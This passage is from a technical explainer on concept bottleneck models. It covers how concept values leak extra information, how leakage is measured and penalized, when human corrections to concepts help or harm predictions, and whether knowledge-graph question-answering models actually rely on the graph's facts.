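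All of these quantities have to be estimated, which adds error. Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage as the gap between the average losses of two classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true concepts and one that predicts it from the true concepts and the network's values together. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate followed the true amount in nearly all settings, but it depended on the type of classifier. Random forests often gave negative results, which are impossible for information, while XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, was the most reliable. In a first trial on models they had trained, leakage fell as λ rose, so a larger λ helps in practice even though it can't rule out very small codes. They had not tried the measure on real data.

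Other tests measure accuracy instead of estimating information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates the problem with a face classifier that raises its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The paper's score, LEAK, starts with the concepts least related to the answer, because any accuracy a useless concept gives must come from leaked information. It then adds the other concepts one by one, comparing at each step how well the learned concepts and the true ones predict the answer.

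Park tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels, so that each image gets the labels of another image, and retraining the model. Since the labels now carry no information about the image or the answer, any accuracy above guessing must come from leakage. His latent class model showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" model, whose concept values are continuous scores, leaked strongly. The test shows how much a design can leak when its concepts are useless, and the same design might leak less when trained on useful ones.

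Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced Irrelevant Concept Contribution, which measures how much decisions depend on irrelevant concepts. Using this measure, they report that image classifiers can match the best accuracy with only relevant concepts that count in favor of the decision. This kind of score suits the experiment with "is a 4" and "is a 5" better than the barrier example, where "red light" is relevant to stopping but its value also contains other information.

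A low leakage score can also come from a model that doesn't use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* computed CTL and ICL for four designs, and an energy-based model got almost perfect scores of 0.0017 and 0.0000. *Measuring What Matters* notes that this model predicts the answer from the image, so putting extra information into the concepts would not have improved its predictions. Leakage scores are therefore informative only together with a check for whether the model bypasses its concepts.

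### More room in a vector

For each concept, a concept embedding model computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a scoring function turns them into a probability p. The label predictor receives the mixture:

v = p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

The display shows p, and the concept loss applies only to p. The vectors have to produce the correct p, but they can also contain any other information that helps predict the label. If the network predicts a red light with p = 1, the label predictor receives all of v⁺. The encoder can compute one v⁺ for a red light with a barrier behind it and another for a red light on an open road, and the display will show 1 both times. Rounding p to 0 or 1 would not remove this extra information, because p is already 1 in both cases.

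Designers accept this because the additional numbers improve accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. In *Measuring What Matters*, a concept embedding model leaked about twice as much as an ordinary concept bottleneck model, with a CTL of 0.098 compared with 0.052 and an ICL of 0.024 compared with 0.012. A probabilistic design, which predicts a distribution for each concept, leaked the most, with a CTL of 0.108 and an ICL of 0.041. Each figure comes from a single training run.

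Parisini and colleagues regard leakage of task information as part of the design of concept embedding models, since the vectors are meant to carry task information that the concepts lack. They found that the vectors also leak information about other concepts.

### Yes-or-no values

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) links leakage to soft values, so the simplest remedy is to round each value to 0 or 1. In the barrier example, 0.1 and 0.2 both become 0, so the "red light" value no longer carries information about the barrier.

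The encoder could still output "yes" for a red light whenever it detects a barrier. The car would stop correctly, and the yes-or-no value would carry information about barriers. But the value would be wrong whenever there was no red light, and people can count those errors. A yes-or-no value that always matches the true concept can't leak any other information.

Real concept predictions aren't that accurate. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained many designs on Koh and colleagues' photographs of 200 bird species, and the models with yes-or-no concepts got about 95.6% of the concepts right. At that accuracy, the pattern of errors across 112 concepts could carry up to 29 bits of information, while identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6. Nothing suggests that real errors carry close to 29 bits, but high concept accuracy alone doesn't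 rule out leakage. Mahinpei's team also found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts gave a predictor more information about digits than they had expected.

Rounding works better with independent training, because the label predictor isn't trained on the encoder's errors and so can't learn to use them as a code.

The results on birds show the drawbacks of these restrictions. "Impurity" here is the Oracle Impurity Score, an older measure of the excess information that concept values contain about other concepts (lower is better).

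| Bird model | Accuracy (%) | Impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.9 | – |
| Soft values, joint training | 70.8 | 4.69 |
| Yes-or-no values, joint training | 65.0 | 4.31 |
| Yes-or-no values, independent training | 64.4 | 3.77 |
| Yes-or-no values, predicted one after another | 76.1 | 3.90 |
| Concept embeddings | 75.9 | 8.74 |

Rounding lowered accuracy by about six percentage points but reduced impurity only a little. Either the yes-or-no models still leaked substantially, or the impurity score also measures things other than leakage. The second explanation is plausible because Parisini and colleagues found CTL and ICL more informative than the older measures. The concept models also did much worse than the one Koh and colleagues had reported (19.9% error), so the differences between rows are more useful than the individual results.

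The fifth row uses a method that Havasi and colleagues designed so that yes-or-no models could compete with soft ones. The encoder predicts the concepts in sequence, taking earlier predictions into account, so once it has predicted "fur" it can rule out "scales". This model was more accurate than the soft one and had a lower impurity score.

For missing concepts, they add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no nodes. This is a bypass, but one that an operator can switch off, in which case a small network fills in the average effect of the unnamed nodes. Comparing the model with and without the side channel also gives an estimate of how complete the named concepts are:

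completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

In the barrier example, this is 0.31 / 0.81 = 0.38, so the named concept accounts for 38% of the image's information about the answer.

### Penalizing the extra information

Rounding discards everything between yes and no. A penalty can instead target the part of the value that has nothing to do with the concept. Let Z₁ be the value or vector at the node for concept C₁, and X the image. Since the encoder computes Z₁ from the image alone, the information in it splits into two parts:

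I(Z₁;X) = I(Z₁;C₁) + I(Z₁;X|C₁)

The first part is information about the concept, and the second is any other information the node keeps from the image. In the barrier example, each part is 1 bit. The concept loss trains the encoder to increase the first part, but nothing in ordinary training reduces the second, so a node can predict a concept perfectly and still encode other information.

*Minimal concept bottleneck models* add I(Z₁;X|C₁) to the loss for every concept. The penalty is hard to compute exactly, but there is a convenient upper limit. Suppose the model adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the encoder's output μ(x), and sets one target m(c) for "yes" and one for "no". Then:

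I(Z₁;X|C₁) ≤ average of ‖μ(x) − m(c)‖² / 2σ²

The right side is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Training to reduce it pulls the values for all red lights toward one target and those for all other scenes toward the other. In the barrier example, the best targets are 0.15 and 0.85, and each value is 0.05 away from its target. With σ = 0.1, the right side is 0.05² / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.125, or 0.18 bits, so the noisy value carries at most 0.18 of the 1 bit about the barrier. Without noise, the label predictor could recover the full bit from any gap, however small, and the encoder could again output 0.001 and 0.002.

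The penalty also covers information about other concepts, so it would force the traffic-light inspector to use a better label predictor. But it also discourages justified uncertainty, since it pulls the concept's value for a red light in fog toward the same target as for one in clear air. Like any strict design, it lowers accuracy when the named concepts are incomplete. Researchers disagree about whether all leakage is bad enough to justify that loss of accuracy.

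Galliamov and colleagues penalize all of I(Z;X), including the wanted information, and rely on the other losses to preserve what is needed to predict the concepts and the answer. On the bird dataset, one version of the penalty reduced the impurity of the soft, jointly trained model from 4.69 to 2.00, and its accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.6%. With concept embeddings, impurity fell from 8.74 to 6.07, still well above that of any model without embeddings. The impurity of independently trained yes-or-no models hardly changed (3.77 to 3.69). On a third dataset, of everyday objects and animals, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of an ordinary network.

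When the measurement was repeated without the half of the bird concepts most useful for the answer, the soft model's impurity more than tripled, to 16.29. The leakage penalty reduced it only to 13.23, so it evidently does not make up for the missing concepts.

It is also unclear why this penalty works. The team estimated that the values in some plain models held less information about the image than those in the penalized models. They argue that the plain models compressed indiscriminately and lost useful information. That may be true, but then compression itself can't explain the penalized models' lower impurity.

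Moreau and colleagues more directly turn CTL into a training loss. The loss is the squared difference between I(Ĉ₁;Y) and I(C₁;Y), so it also penalizes the network when a value carries less information about the answer than the true concept does. They also replace the weighted sum in the label predictor with one adjustable curve for each pair of concept and answer, which people can still plot and read. A more flexible label predictor leaves the encoder less to make up for, as with the traffic lights.

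Their news classifier shows the effect of the loss. It sorts articles with pictures into sports, music, food and technology, and one of its concepts is "athletic performance". Early in training, this concept's value was highest for sports, as expected, but it also differed clearly between music, food and technology, though there is no obvious reason it should. Later, the values for those three topics became nearly equal. On average across both kinds of label predictor, the loss cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%.

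The table compares the full method with others on the news articles and on 15 of the 200 bird species.

| Model | News: accuracy (%) | News: CTL | Birds: accuracy (%) | Birds: CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.5 | – | 91.3 | – |
| Independent training | 97.3 | 0.027 | 66.2 | 0.032 |
| Label-free | 98.1 | 0.388 | 69.8 | 0.063 |
| Temporary bypass during training | 98.3 | 0.377 | 70.2 | 0.029 |
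| Leakage loss and flexible label predictor | 97.7 | 0.005 | 79.3 | 0.026 |

On the news data, removing nearly all the measured leakage lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On the bird data, the new method was by far the most accurate concept model but still 12 points less accurate than the ordinary network. Using a larger network for the birds raised accuracy to 85.3%, but it also raised CTL to 0.045, above the 0.025 of independent training.

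These scores use the concept annotations as ground truth, and here programs produced those annotations. A language model proposed the list of news concepts, and other models then annotated each article by measuring how closely the embeddings of its text and picture matched the embedding of each concept phrase. Each annotation is a continuous number that can carry as much extra information as the concept values it is used to check. If the annotation for "athletic performance" already differs between food and music articles, the loss trains the network to keep that difference, and CTL doesn't count it as leakage.

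## Whether correcting a concept corrects the decision

A concept value that leaks may still be useful if people can correct it. An operator who reads "red light 0.9" doesn't know whether that number affects the car's decision. If she sets it to 0 and the car drives on, she has evidence that it does. Supporters of concept models therefore treat intervention as their best argument. Experiments can test this argument, because answers should improve as people supply more of the true concept values.

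### The original procedure

Koh and colleagues used a program to simulate people correcting concepts. For each test image, the program replaced the network's value for a concept with the true value from the annotations, then ran the label predictor again. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

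The birds needed a workaround. In most of the bird models, the label predictor receives a raw score ℓ for each concept, from which the network computes the probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

A score of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.9 and a score of 4.6 gives 0.99, but no finite score gives exactly 1. Koh and colleagues therefore set each corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its training scores for a "yes" and the 5th percentile for a "no". They also corrected related concepts together, so that one answer about wing color set all the wing-color concepts. Accuracy improved substantially, but this took corrections to several groups of concepts, which the program picked in random order.

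The percentiles are only a guess at what the label predictor expects. Suppose fewer than 5% of the training scenes contain a red light, and the encoder gives all of these the highest scores. The 95th percentile is then a score from a scene without a red light, and the label predictor would receive that score when the operator answers "yes". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* objects more generally that the workaround ignores how the scores are distributed and so violates Bayes' rule. Koh and colleagues also had doubts about the workaround. When they connected a label predictor to the probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

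How well corrections worked also depended on the model's training and design. The independently trained model did best when all ten x-ray concepts were corrected, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values. A jointly trained model with a very low weight on the concept loss got slightly worse when corrected. Replacing the small network in the label predictor with a weighted sum also made corrections less effective, even though both versions had predicted concepts and answers about equally well before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this, but it shows that accurate concepts and answers don't guarantee that corrections will work well.

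The bird results look better than they should for another reason, which also affects later experiments on the same photographs. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same concept values. The "true" values therefore describe the species rather than the individual bird. Together, the 112 values always identify the species, so entering all of them is close to entering the answer.

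### How a correction can do harm

In the driving system described earlier, the only concept, "red light", also encodes whether there is a barrier. The car stops whenever the value is above 0.15, and for a barrier alone the value is 0.2. If an operator confirms that there is no red light and sets the value to 0, the car drives into the barrier. Using the 5th percentile instead of 0 doesn't help, because it is 0.1, the value for an empty road, which is still below the threshold. If operators entered the true value in every scene, accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%, even though the concept was already correct in every scene.

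*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* found the same effect in photographs of clothing. Its eight concepts include "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so a predictor that uses the true values gets 60% of the items right. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%. The model's accuracy fell to about 60% as a program corrected more of its concepts, because each correction erased some of the extra information in the predicted values.

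A bypass can instead make the edit do nothing. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) added a bypass of unnamed units to a bird model with 22 named concepts. With 20 unnamed units, corrections still improved the answers. With 500 and no special training, accuracy barely changed no matter how many concepts a program corrected. The models predicted the concepts about equally well, so the difference must come from how much the label predictor relied on them.

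A third kind of failure occurs when a correction produces a combination of values that was absent from the label predictor's training. For example, if an operator sets "red light" to 0, an unnamed unit may still encode the red light that the network mistakenly detected. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) consider such combinations the key to why corrections can backfire. They can arise even with a complete concept set, for instance if someone sets "red light" to 1 and leaves "green light" at 1.

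Unfamiliar images can also weaken corrections. A concept embedding model computes its vectors for "present" and "absent" from the image. If the image is unlike anything in training, the operator can choose the right vector and still pass on unusual values. Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends leakage, accepts that it may severely weaken corrections for such images.

### What an incomplete concept set costs

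Designers keep leaks and bypasses because strict models can be much less accurate. Marcou and colleagues measured this on the birds and on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, first with all the concepts and then with most of them removed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before any concepts were corrected. The third column gives results for a weighted sum trained and tested on the true concept values.

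| Task | Ordinary network | True concept values | Yes-or-no concepts only | With 20 unnamed units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 68.6 | 100 | 69.6 | 71.8 |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 64.8 | 84.9 | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| Animals, 85 concepts | 92.9 | 100 | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 92.5 | 76.2 | 68.2 | 91.8 |

The strict model loses almost nothing with the full sets, but with the reduced sets it falls about 20 points behind the model with unnamed units on both tasks, apparently for a different reason on each.

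The nine concepts leave out much of what distinguishes the animals, so even their true values give only 76.2% accuracy. The model with unnamed units reaches 91.8%, and at least part of the difference must come from information outside the nine concepts. For the birds, however, the true values of 22 concepts give 84.9%, more than any network in the table, so the strict model's 47.9% must be due largely to errors in its predicted concepts. With 112 concepts, the label predictor can often make up for a few errors because many concepts indicate the same species. With 22, a single error can change the predicted species.

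The unnamed units supply information missing from the named concepts on the animals, but on the birds they may largely correct the named concepts. In that case, the display shows concept values that the rest of the network has partly offset.

### The case for harmless leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argued in June 2026 that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. He says concept sets are usually incomplete in practice and people expect a model to be accurate, so a useful model needs some way to get the missing information to the label predictor. He calls leakage *benign* if it passes on this information without interfering with corrections.

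His definition divides what the model computes for each concept into the part that an intervention overwrites and a remainder that it leaves alone. Let C̄₁ be the first part for concept C₁, let R₁ be its remainder, and let R be all the remainders together. The first condition is *sufficiency*:

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

The remainders should contain all the information about the answer that the image adds to the true concepts. The second condition is *localization*:

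I(Y;C̄₁|R₁, the other concepts' representations) ≈ I(Y;C₁|the other true concepts)

This means that the model's information about a concept should be in the part that people can overwrite. The driving system that combines the red light and the barrier into one number fails because editing that number erases the information about the barrier. A separate unnamed unit for the barrier would solve that problem. But the formula for localization doesn't quite capture the idea. With one accurate node for the red light and one accurate unit for the barrier, the left side of the formula is 0.5 bits and the right side is 0.31 bits, even though the node and the unit are perfectly separate.

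To achieve sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss to training:

intervention loss = average task loss with every named concept set to its true value

With the true values in place, the label predictor has C and R to work with. If it is flexible enough, the lowest average loss it can reach is the remaining uncertainty about the answer:

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The data determine H(Y|C), so training can lower this limit only by increasing I(Y;R|C), the information about Y that the remainders add to the concepts.

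He has no such derivation for localization, which is hard to measure or train directly. He expects it to arise as a by-product because networks tend to learn simple solutions. During training, the label predictor repeatedly receives the true value of "red light" in a fixed place, and using that value is simpler than having the encoder store the same information again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained an ordinary network with no concept loss while overwriting 22 of its neurons with true concept values. After training, corrections improved its answers. The neurons' own values also predicted the concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, where 50% is chance.

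His main test compares two models on the bird dataset, using only 7 of its 28 concept groups, or 22 concepts. The first model has only these concepts, and its two parts are trained independently, so it leaks very little. The second also has 500 unnamed units and is trained with the intervention loss.

| | Strict model | With 500 unnamed units |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average AUC for the concepts | 93.9% | 93.7% |

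The second model was far more accurate and predicted the concepts almost as well. It also responded to corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the strict model was with all 22 concepts corrected.

Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the two models use the concepts in the same way. The label predictor in both is a weighted sum, so he compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five. Two strict models with different random starting values shared 4.45, and the difference is not statistically significant. Without the intervention loss, the model with 500 unnamed units shared only 2.0 with the strict one. He concludes that anyone who calls the strict model interpretable should say the same of a well-trained leaky one. In his view, both partly explain their answers, and the strict model is much less accurate without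 explaining its answers any better.

The intervention loss works less well if an edit erases the leaked information. On a nine-concept version of the animal task, jointly trained models with one number per concept were initially more accurate than the strict model, but became less accurate as a program corrected their concepts.

### What the largest weights leave out

The comparison of top weights is good evidence that the leaky model ranks the named concepts much as the strict one does. It doesn't measure how much of the answer comes from the unnamed units. For each species, the label predictor computes:

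score = (weights × named concepts) + (weights × unnamed units) + constant

Suppose the five largest weights all belong to named concepts and equal 1. Since concept values run from 0 to 1, these five can raise the score by at most 5. If each of the 500 unnamed units has a weight of 0.05 and a value of 1, together they add 25, yet none of them appears among the top five. The scale of an unnamed unit is also arbitrary. Multiplying its values by ten and dividing its weight by ten moves the unit down the list without changing any answer.

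Espinosa Zarlenga's correction experiment is more informative. Once a program has set all 22 concepts to their true values, the named nodes can't leak anything. The leaky model still does better than the strict model with the same true values, so the unnamed units must supply the difference. Before corrections, the gap is 26 percentage points. Some of that could come from leakage in the named values, but most of it probably comes from the unnamed units. So the leaky model is right where the strict one is wrong in at least a quarter of the photographs, and a reader who sees only the 22 concepts would have little idea why.

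There are ways to estimate the share directly. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* treats the named concepts and the unnamed side channel as two groups, and asks how much each group lowers the prediction loss. A group's importance is the average of its contribution when added first and when added second:

concept share = importance of concepts / (importance of concepts + importance of side channel)

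Suppose the concepts alone lower the loss by 1.0, the side channel alone by 2.0, and both together by 2.2. The importance of each is the average of how much it lowers the loss alone and how much further it lowers the loss when added to the other. This is (1.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6 for the concepts and (2.0 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.6 for the side channel. The concept share is therefore 0.6 / 2.2 = 0.27, even if all the largest weights belong to concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga does not report this share for his bird model.

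Designers can raise this share by randomly switching off the whole side channel during training, so that the label predictor learns to work without it. In the clothing experiments, models with a higher concept share also gained more from corrections. The side channel seemed to fill gaps in the concept set. Its output varied a lot for shirts and T-shirts, which the eight concepts don't distinguish, but was nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts do distinguish.

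Even a high concept share leaves much unexplained. The developers aimed for a share above 0.5, but their clothing model got 92.4% of the items right with the side channel, and a version built without one got 57.1%.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

The intervention loss trains a model for the case in which someone corrects everything. A radiologist or a driver would more likely correct two or three values and leave the rest. In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, a group that includes Espinosa Zarlenga, examined what happens then. For any set S of corrected concepts, they define:

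harm(S) = average task loss after correcting S − average task loss before any correction

A positive number means that the true values made the predictions worse.

They first prove that sufficiency and localization don't prevent corrections from doing harm. For any amount of harm, there is a model that has perfect localization and is arbitrarily close to sufficiency, yet correcting it does more harm than that. The proof works because a correction can move an error instead of removing it.

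For example, a network steering a car toward an exit might have a named concept for whether the car is driving north or south, and an unnamed unit that encodes whether the exit is to the east or the west. The four combinations are equally common, and each requires a slightly different steering angle.

| Direction (named) | Exit (unnamed) | Right steering angle |
|---|---|---|
| North | East | 30° right |
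| South | West | 32° right |
| North | West | 30° left |
| South | East | 32° left |

In one scene out of a hundred, the encoder reverses both the car's direction and the exit's. When a car is driving north toward an exit on the east, the encoder outputs "south" and "west", and the car steers 32° right, which is only 2° off. An operator then corrects "south" to "north". The label predictor now has "north" and "west", so the car steers 30° left, away from the exit. Localization holds exactly here, and the unnamed unit falls only 0.08 bits short of sufficiency.

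Verghese and colleagues tested how often this happens in trained networks. They made 80 selections of 50 bird concepts and trained three models on each. For every model, a program corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and recorded the harm along the way.

| Training | Harm after all corrections | Largest harm along the way | Orders with harm at some point | Correct species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
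| Ordinary | 0.0198 | – | – | 77.9% |
| With intervention loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| With intervention loss and step-by-step loss | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

The paper's main text gives no averages for the cells marked with a dash.

With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts no longer made the predictions worse on average, as intended. But in 91.2% of the orders of correction, the predictions were at some point worse than with no correction at all. The step-by-step loss penalizes the model whenever one more correct value increases the task loss. It reduced the largest harm by about 93%, but about half of the orders still had a harmful step.

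These percentages count any increase in the average loss, and most of the increases were small. But large changes in both directions can cancel out in an average over thousands of photographs, and an operator deals with one scene at a time. The corrections were also made in random order, whereas a person would probably start with the values that look wrong. Corrections did more harm when the 50 concepts left out more of what determines the species, which is also when designers have the most reason to add unnamed units.

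### How an edit spreads through a graph

If partial corrections fail because the corrected value no longer fits the others, one remedy is to let the others change too. Marcou and colleagues do this for unnamed units. Their model learns how strongly the scores of named concepts and unnamed units vary together. When someone corrects one concept, it adjusts each unit:

change in unit = (covariance with the concept / variance of the concept) × change in concept

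If the variance is 4 and the covariance is 2, raising the score for "red light" by 3 raises the unit's expected score by 1.5. With the intervention loss, this model exceeded 90% accuracy on the birds once a program had corrected all 22 concepts. It was also more accurate than a concept embedding model when the program corrected only a few concepts, which is more realistic.

In the graph model by Xu and colleagues, an edit spreads by message passing. Suppose "red light" has the value 0.9 and "cars waiting" has 0.6, and the edge between them has a weight of 0.5. After the model rescales the weights, each node keeps two thirds of its own value and takes one third of its neighbor's in each round. Leaving out the non-linear function and using the same weights every time, three rounds give:

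| | "Red light" | "Cars waiting" |
|---|---|---|
| No edit: start | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| No edit: after three rounds | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| "Red light" set to 0: start | 0 | 0.60 |
| "Red light" set to 0: after three rounds | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The edit correctly lowers the estimate for waiting cars. But although the operator entered 0 for "red light", the label predictor receives 0.29 because the neighboring concept raises the value again. Xu and colleagues report that corrections helped more with the graph than without it. They also found that corrupting well-connected concepts did less damage than corrupting isolated ones, since uncorrupted neighbors compensated for the errors. The same mechanism can weaken a person's correction if the neighbors are wrong.

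*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a graph, drawn in advance by people, that links concepts to each other and to the answers. Correcting "clothes" can change "tops", which can then change the answer. Each answer depends only on the concepts with an edge to it, so people know which values are worth checking. The edges also blocked leakage in the clothing task. One version with neither these edges nor a side channel scored 30 points more than the true concepts allow, and adding the edges removed that excess.

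### Whether a learned edge reflects a real dependency

A graph learned in training is harder to trust. Xu and colleagues start training with random edge weights. To check the learned graph, they replaced it with one made from 50 pairs of closely related bird concepts listed by ChatGPT. Accuracy was 77.69% with ChatGPT's graph and 77.14% with the learned one. They take this to suggest that the learned graph is about as good as a real one, but accuracy can't show which edges are right if two different graphs give nearly the same result.

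Some learned edges make sense, such as the one between "a loud, harsh cry" and "a raucous call". Others may result more from the training method. One of the model's losses produced overly dense graphs when used alone, and another produced overly sparse ones. Training with concept annotations also produced denser graphs than training without them. The relations between birds' features were the same in all these runs, so the differences in the number of edges came from the training.

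Causal concept graph models arrange concepts by cause and effect, using a graph that either a program discovers or people supply. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* compared the two versions. On the clothing task with eight concepts, the model with a discovered graph got 68.8% right, with large differences between runs, while the one with a supplied graph got 90.7%. On a task about smiling faces, they did about equally well (81.7% and 81.5%). After corrections, these models scored above 84.5%, the highest accuracy possible from the true facial concepts alone, so they were also using information beyond the named concepts.

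Even a readable causal graph may be wrong about the world. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* distinguishes causal transparency, where people can see how concepts influence each other in the model, from causal reliability, where those influences match reality. If a model has an edge between two concepts that are independent in reality, people can correctly predict how editing one will change the other, even though the other shouldn't change.

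The kind of edge needed depends on the reason for the edit. If the network has missed that the windshield wipers are on, correcting this should raise its estimate for rain, because running wipers are evidence of rain. A learned correlation is enough for that. If someone instead asks what would happen if the driver switched the wipers on, the estimate should stay the same. A causal graph gives the right answer to this hypothetical, but its edits spread only from causes to effects, so it would not infer rain from the corrected wiper value. A correlation graph would infer rain in both cases. The operator enters the same value each time, so one of the two answers will be wrong unless the system also records whether she is correcting an error or asking a hypothetical.

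## Whether answers depend on what the knowledge graph says

People can intervene on a knowledge graph too. If a model's answer depends on a fact in the graph, changing or deleting that fact should change the answer. Researchers have tested this on small networks that turn the graph into a vector, and on large language models that receive its facts as text.

### How a model can display a path without using it

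Recall the classifier that scores answers to "What should a driver do at a red light?" from a text embedding and a graph embedding. To get its attention weights, the graph encoder computes a number s for every path and converts these numbers into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a path = e^s / (sum of e^s over all the paths)

The graph embedding is the sum of the paths' embeddings in these proportions. Suppose the path (red light, requires, stopping) has a weight of 0.8. The display then presents it as the reason for answering "stop". But the classifier applies its own weights to the graph embedding afterwards. If it computes a weighted sum, each score splits into a part from the text and a part from the graph:

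| Candidate | From the text | From the graph | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Wave | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The text determines the answer here, and the graph slightly favors "wave". The attention weights don't show how little the graph contributes, because they always add up to 1. If there is only one path, its weight is always 1.

A path can also mislead people even when the graph affects the answer. The graph embedding may depend on the number of paths rather than the facts in them, or it may have lost distinctions present in the graph.

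### Scrambling every fact

Raman and colleagues trained each model with the true ConceptNet graph, froze its weights, altered every edge and ran the test questions again. A model that reasons from facts as people do should lose accuracy after this change. The experiments date from 2020 and used BERT-Base, a language model far weaker than current ones, as the text encoder. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one of the models, MHGRN, averaged over three runs. Each question has five candidate answers in CommonsenseQA and four in OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science.

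| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped between edges | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| Least plausible relation on every edge | 52.2 | 67.6 |
| Edges redirected to other entities | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by a learned program | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Graph embedding set to zero | 54.0 | 66.4 |
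| Separate model trained without a graph | 53.4 | 62.0 |

On OpenBookQA, scrambling lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The model trained with a graph scored six points higher than the text-only model. Most of that gain doesn't require a graph at test time, since accuracy was still 66.4% with the graph embedding set to zero. Training with a graph may have produced a better text encoder, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

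On CommonsenseQA, the model did need the graph. All four simple alterations removed the gain of almost four points, while the learned alteration kept a little more than half of it. The program that learned to alter the graph replaced relations one at a time, choosing each replacement from the least plausible options, and was trained to move the frozen model's predictions closer to the right answers. A separate scoring model rated the average plausibility of the facts at 0.94 before these changes and 0.31 after.

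The program was therefore searching for absurd graphs on which the model still did well. It found some, so good accuracy doesn't guarantee that the graph's facts make sense to people. The model could still be using its graph, though, because the search may have found relations whose embeddings happen to help.

The same team tested systems that recommend films and music. One of them, RippleNet, had an AUC of 97.5% for films both with the true graph and with swapped relations. Redirecting the edges lowered it to 93.4%, and deleting nearly all of them lowered it to 90.2%. RippleNet evidently relied on which items were linked but not on what the links meant. Explaining a recommendation by saying that two films share a director would therefore have cited a relation that made no difference to its AUC. Another system, KGCN, hardly needed the right links. Giving each item random neighbors lowered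 its AUC only from 96.6% to 96.2%, although deleting the edges lowered it to 90.4%.

Individual answers can change even when average accuracy barely does. With accuracy at 68.0% before an alteration and 67.6% after it, as many as 32% of the questions could have gone from wrong to right while slightly more went from right to wrong. A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous. The frozen model was never trained on scrambled graphs, so it may have done worse because the input was unfamiliar, not because the facts were false. This could explain why deleting the edges on CommonsenseQA left it below the text-only model. The experiment also didn't test whether removing the path a model displayed for an answer would change that answer.

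### What people made of the paths

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily on questions it had answered correctly. One question was about a man who decides not to print his cards because he wants to be more personal. The true graph supplied the path (print, antonym, handwritten), which the raters found readable and useful. The altered graph supplied (print, not desires, handwritten), which they found neither readable nor useful.

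Most paths scored poorly even with the true graph. On a scale from 0 to 1, readability averaged 0.36 on both sets of questions, and usefulness averaged 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. With the altered graph, readability on OpenBookQA fell to 0.20, but the other scores hardly changed.

The usefulness scores are less bad than they look because the raters saw a path for every candidate answer, including the wrong ones. If only right answers can have useful paths, the highest possible average is 0.20 with five candidates and 0.25 with four. The raters agreed only slightly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19), so small differences between the averages mean little.

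### Counting edges

If a model doesn't need sensible facts, its graph encoder may be doing something much simpler than reasoning. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for the simplest encoder that would work. (A GNN, or graph neural network, passes numbers along the edges of a graph.) They first pruned three existing graph encoders, including MHGRN, by training them to use as few weights as possible. The encoders stayed as accurate without any of the initial node embeddings, but they still needed the information about what kind of relation each edge represented.

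The team then built an encoder that stores a single number at each node and edge. An edge's number initially depends only on its relation and the types of the nodes it connects, such as whether a node comes from the question or the candidate answer. The encoder adds these numbers along the edges for two rounds, and the total becomes the graph's part of the score.

An even simpler version counts the edges of each kind and feeds the counts to a small network. Suppose the graph for "stop" has one "requires" edge and two "related to" edges, while the graph for "wave" has one "related to" edge. If the network gives the two kinds weights of 0.9 and 0.3, "stop" scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.5 and "wave" scores 0.3. Replacing every concept's name with a meaningless one, as McDermott advised, would change neither score if it were done after the program had selected these edges.

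| Model | Weights in the graph encoder | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | – | 68.7 | 64.8 |
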